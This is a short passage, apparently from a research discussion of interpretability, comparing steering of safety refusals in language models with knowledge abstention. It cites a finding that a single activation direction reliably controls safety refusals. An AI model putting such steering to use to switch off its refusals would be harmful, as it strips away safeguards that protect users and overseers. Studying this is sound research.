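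These steering results don't show that the model uses the shared part at natural values. The two behaviours may also differ in complexity. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that a single direction is enough to control safety refusals reliably, while even five directions fail to capture refusal in general contexts. If knowledge abstention is more like refusal in general contexts, one feature should account for only a small part of it, and Che and Li's low figure for the unknown-entity feature would be a poor guide to what a single refusal direction can do.
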